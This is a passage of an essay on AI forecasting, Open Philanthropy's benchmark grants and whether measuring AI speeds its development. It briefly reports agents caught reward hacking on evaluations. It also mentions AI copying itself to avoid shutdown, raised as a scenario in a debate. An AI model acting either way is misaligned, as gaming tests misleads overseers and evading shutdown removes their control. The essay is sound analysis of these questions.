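Individual experts differed widely. For example, a quarter of them gave AI a greater than 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues calculated that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

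In one of the most quoted findings, the experts gave an average figure of 23% for a "rapid" AI scenario, the one closest to what leaders of AI companies predict. But they were predicting what the panel itself would say in 2030, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will happen. A blogger called titotal published a breakdown of the resulting error, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report.

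The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Something similar happened in LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The panel forecast the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that most people's views had changed little since the first survey. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact on society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and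 the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Todd, a writer on AI who is more bullish than most, compared many people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd also underestimated progress in his own forecasts, which included a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

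Todd's comparison covers one short period of very fast progress, so it can't show whether company leaders or experts are right about 2040 or about catastrophe. Experts sometimes overestimate AI, too. Those METR consulted expected it to help the developers in its study a great deal, but it slowed them down. Still, if a panel like LEAP gives a central estimate for a benchmark score a few years away, recent experience suggests that AI will probably reach that score sooner.

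### From evidence to agreement to policy

The last step of Cotra's argument is that better evidence would lead to agreement among researchers, and that this agreement would lead to policy. In the slides for *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, her team pointed out that much regulation, including companies' self-regulation, already depended on tests of what AI can do.

The drafters' early evidence that harder tests lead people to agree was a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The study covered what people thought would change their minds, and no participant saw a surprising result from such a test and then revised a forecast.

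Discussion also did little to resolve the disagreement. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worrier's fell from 25% to 20%. But three of the six worriers who became less worried attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't persist simply because the participants had failed to listen.

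The two sides also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Sceptics gave this a 90% chance and worriers 88%. But the median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Benchmarks can help estimate when AI will be able to do people's jobs, but they can do little to settle the disagreement about what happens afterwards.

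Cotra's April 2025 conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is more encouraging. Narayanan described what would change his mind. An agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. So would evidence that AI companies were letting their systems make decisions at the level of a team leader and move significant sums of money. He also wanted more studies that fall between benchmarks and anecdotes, including trials comparing people with and without AI.

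But Narayanan was unmoved by the idea of an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would have impressed the sceptics in the 2023 study. He thought people should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and build defences that don't depend on this being difficult. So a test that is decisive for one sceptic can be nearly irrelevant to another.

Cotra then asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather screen the materials needed to make the virus. When she pressed him, he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't switch to open models of similar ability. He doubted that governments should restrict open models in advance, because they would lose legitimacy by imposing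 heavy rules to prevent speculative harms.

So even if Narayanan and Cotra had agreed on how to read very alarming evidence, they would not have immediately agreed on a policy. They did agree that AI companies should disclose more about how they use their systems, though they had not settled who was right about the risk. Narayanan thought this measure was light enough to justify on present evidence, and Cotra saw it as a way to find out whether her fears were coming true.

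By 2026 the wider disagreement was as large as ever. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, described estimates of AI's peak effect on economic growth that ran from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Each side had an explanation for why the other kept getting it wrong, and Cotra thought they were starting from different periods of history. Those who expect a small effect look at about 150 years of roughly 2% growth, a rate that electricity and computers sustained but did not raise. Those who expect a large one look at how growth has sped up over thousands of years, and think it will speed up again if AI and robots can do all the work of producing more AI and robots.

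She still wanted more trials, including ones inside AI companies that gave some teams a new tool before others. She was also excited about LEAP, because it makes people commit to predictions and connect them to their broader views. But she was looking for a signal that was both early and hard to dismiss, and the studies so far tend to be only one of these. She wanted companies to publish their data instead of sending it only to governments, partly so that someone like Narayanan could look at it and change his mind in public. The 2023 study somewhat supports this idea, since one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

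Governments, meanwhile, have used tests of agents without waiting for agreement. When Open Philanthropy published the benchmark request, the UK's AI Safety Institute was already using METR's task standard, a common format that lets different groups share tests. The British and American institutes later used Cybench in their testing. None of this is evidence of agreement, because an official can run a hacking test without having a view on whether AI will transform the economy, and officials who run the same test can still disagree about how to respond to a high score.

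## Whether measuring AI would speed it up

A benchmark showing that agents are close to doing valuable work could do real harm, because investors may respond by putting more money into AI, and dangerous systems may then arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Cotra wrote in her email to the 47 people she consulted about the requests, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI".

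Good benchmark scores can show investors and executives that a product is feasible. Researchers can also use a benchmark as a target by trying two designs, keeping whichever scores better and repeating. The people best qualified to test agents often build them too, so a grant for testing may subsidise the building. In the launch webinar for *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, Open Philanthropy's staff suggested keeping some benchmarks private. That would stop researchers from using them as targets, but outsiders couldn't check them and would find it harder to agree on what the results mean.

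Cotra replied that two benefits outweighed the harm. Better measurement would convince people that powerful AI was coming soon, if that was true, and it would allow precautions that take effect when a system reaches a measured level of ability. If powerful AI is far off, good tests should produce low scores, which won't excite many investors. Most of the harm and benefit arise if it is close, and then the balance depends on whether the news motivates the people building AI more than it motivates the people trying to make it safe.

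### Christiano's case for sharing what is known

Paul Christiano had argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, in July 2023, that the second group would respond more. Cotra ruled METR out of applying for a grant because Christiano, her husband, then ran its parent organisation.

Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. The people advancing AI fastest work with the models and already have a good sense of what the models can do, while outsiders depend on published results. The enthusiasts were also already short of computing power and trained scientists, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. He thought policy was more sensitive to clear evidence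 and consensus.

Christiano also expected faster progress on agents in 2023 to slow progress later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models. If they were neglecting agents, a little extra money could later produce a sudden jump, and doing some of the easy work early would make that jump smaller. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He thought a later day was probably worth twice as much for technical safety work, and often more, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study. If it was worth twice as much, the half day regained would make up for the day lost. But he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day regained, and at 0 nothing would offset the lost day.

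Another part of his argument has held up poorly. He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can read and judge. He also thought they might become as useful as humans before anyone saw serious "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the job. By 2025 evaluators were catching agents reward hacking on their tests. Developers also now train models on whole agent tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model on feedback from the programs it ran, so its skill as an agent came partly from training and not only from steps people had designed.

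Christiano said he would become more doubtful if most people in some relevant community turned out to oppose sharing. He believed most researchers who think about AI safety supported it, but he had no figures until Cotra collected some two months later.

### The survey

She was worried about a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe with a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several funders could each pay for a project, and each wants only what is best for the world. If the project would do harm, most of them may see that, but it will still go ahead if even one misjudges it, so the most optimistic funder in effect decides for everyone.

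Let *V* be the project's true value, and let each of *N* funders estimate it with an independent random error. *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one funder wrongly thinks the project is good is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder makes the mistake 16% of the time. With five funders, the chance that at least one makes it is 58%. If the five vote and respect the majority, the chance of going ahead falls to 3%.

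Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would then decide. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggested a majority vote, among other remedies. They conceded that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks have often been responsible for progress. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them.

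Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, staff of AI companies and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism. Thirty replied, including Bostrom and Christiano. Sixteen chose "Yay, I like it!" as their first reaction, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked the idea or had no strong instinct. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

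The main question was whether the request would be positive or negative overall, ignoring what else the money and effort could achieve:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

"Positive" meant only that respondents were as confident as they ever got on disputed questions of AI strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 11, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

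Cotra published the results on the day the requests came out, and wrote that 97% of respondents (29 of 30) would not vote to stop them. She inferred this from their answers to a question about whether the request would do good, and her count includes the four people who had no idea. Of all respondents, 83% thought it would do good, but more than half of those only leaned that way.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed her, the count would still have been 25 in favour, 18 against and four undecided. But that would have been a deeply divided field, and such a split is consistent with the published figures.

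Cotra's choice of invitees is more open to doubt. One reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had picked the respondents herself and had opened her email with "I want to launch". The survey was not anonymous either, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to answer favourably. Bostrom and colleagues had left open whether the voters in such a poll should be those able to act, those competent to judge or everyone affected. Cotra polled people she considered competent. That is defensible, but polling them corrects only the mistakes they don't share, and they may have had many of the same arguments in mind.

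Eight respondents let Cotra publish their answers under their names. The only respondent who thought the request would probably do harm wasn't among them, so readers can't see that person's reasoning.

### The doubts of Soares and Habryka

Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered "no idea", made the most searching criticism in the published answers. He agreed that the world probably needed to see what AI could do, but he saw a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and make people feel safe when they weren't. He also thought an accurate warning might not help, because he saw no workable plan for responding to one. He expected people either to carry on regardless or to realise they were in deep trouble and switch to a very different way of building AI. He would have preferred to start that switch immediately, with hard limits on the current kind of system.

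The worry about false security is harder to answer than the worry about acceleration, because it challenges the benefit that was supposed to justify the risk of acceleration. Cybench shows why it was reasonable. An official reassured by the benchmark's low first scores would have had little more than a year before an agent solved most of the tasks. If-then commitments at least attempt to provide the plan that Soares found missing, but they only help if companies keep them when a system crosses the threshold.

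Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned towards supporting the request, depending on how much agent development it would fund or encourage. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading language model in many game environments, but that smaller projects, under about $1 million, to adapt existing models were probably fine. The final rules partly addressed his concern by excluding projects that mainly aimed to build better agents.

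Jonathan Uesato was confident that the request would do good, and more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which he thought were easier to interpret and less closely tied to advancing AI in general. Open Philanthropy went on to fund both these and tests of ordinary office work and programming, where an AI that scores higher is also a better product.

### The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants

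The rule against building better agents applied to the funded projects, not to the grantees' other work. In July 2024, defun complained in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. One was a May 2024 award of $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, recorded in Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. His LinkedIn profile gave his goal as building "intelligent agents". The other was the Carnegie Mellon grant to Graham Neubig, a co-founder of All Hands AI, which was developing the open-source programming agent OpenDevin.

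Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau had anticipated this at the launch webinar. In remarks that defun quoted, he said grantees would put some effort into building a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but he expected most of the effort to go into "performing the measurement".

One person who replied to defun thought it could be right to fund the good part of someone's work even if another part did harm, especially when the funder can easily check whether they delivered, as with a benchmark. He accepted that a benchmark might give developers a target, but thought they would probably have used another benchmark anyway, while the public would gain information it would otherwise lack. He still guessed that the results would be underwhelming for the money. Another commenter thought the grants might be worthwhile if they drew ten academics into AI safety rather than one.

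Nadeau's forecast was fairly accurate for Carnegie Mellon. TheAgentCompany is clearly a benchmark, although Xu and colleagues ran many of their tests with Neubig's own agent software, by then called OpenHands.

The Princeton case is less clear. Narasimhan had helped to create SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in open-source software. In 2025 members of the same team published *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), which described a way of planting bugs in working programs to produce practice tasks that developers could use directly to make agents better. They also released 50,000 of these tasks. After training on successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small open model solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, up from about 7%. Yang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen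 Horowitz for funding but don't name a grant, so the Princeton award may or may not have paid for this work.

### What the benchmarks did to development

Tools from the teams that defun complained about helped to train later agents. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) trained a coding model on 5,016 recorded attempts from SWE-smith, and the model reached 48.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba's Qwen team built on SWE-smith and three similar projects to make about 800,000 practice tasks, and used agent programs including SWE-agent and OpenHands to generate training examples for its model.

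It is much less clear that they brought powerful AI closer. Kimi-Dev scored about level with a Claude model from eleven months earlier, and it learned from examples that came from another Claude model. This looks more like helping others catch up than advancing the best systems. Developers also had alternatives. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that SWE-smith's data worked slightly less well than a smaller rival set. All 50,000 SWE-smith tasks cost $1,360 to make and took one researcher about 20 hours, so any AI company could have done something similar.

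Benchmarks might also help AI companies raise money. In March 2024 the startup Cognition promoted its programming agent, Devin, with a SWE-bench score of 13.86%. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), this was well above the previous best for an agent working unassisted. Maginative's *Cognition AI Raises $175M at $2B Valuation, One Month After Series A* cited the score in covering the company's next funding round, but attributed the valuation to an investor frenzy over AI startups in general. All of this began before the Princeton grant, so it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy's money did. SWE-bench lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz among its supporters. AI companies and investors evidently find the benchmark useful, and they might well have kept it going without a philanthropist.

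There is a stronger case that METR's time-horizon chart changed behaviour. Wall Street investors use it to follow AI progress, according to a New York Times article listed in Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR*. The essay *measuring is not enough anymore*, by someone who built one of METR's tasks, compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers invested to keep up with that curve because they expected their rivals to do so. The essay says that AI companies are doing the same with METR's curve and that the work has, on balance, probably increased the risk of catastrophe.

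That is a plausible mechanism, but the curve can't confirm it. It starts with models from 2019, years before METR drew it, so the chart did not cause the early growth. David Rein of METR said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that spending and computing power had probably been growing exponentially too, and that this might be the whole explanation. To isolate the effect of measurement, someone would have to know what companies would have built and what investors would have funded without the public scores. Internal records might show that a company trained a model to beat a particular benchmark, but not whether it would have made the same progress using another one.
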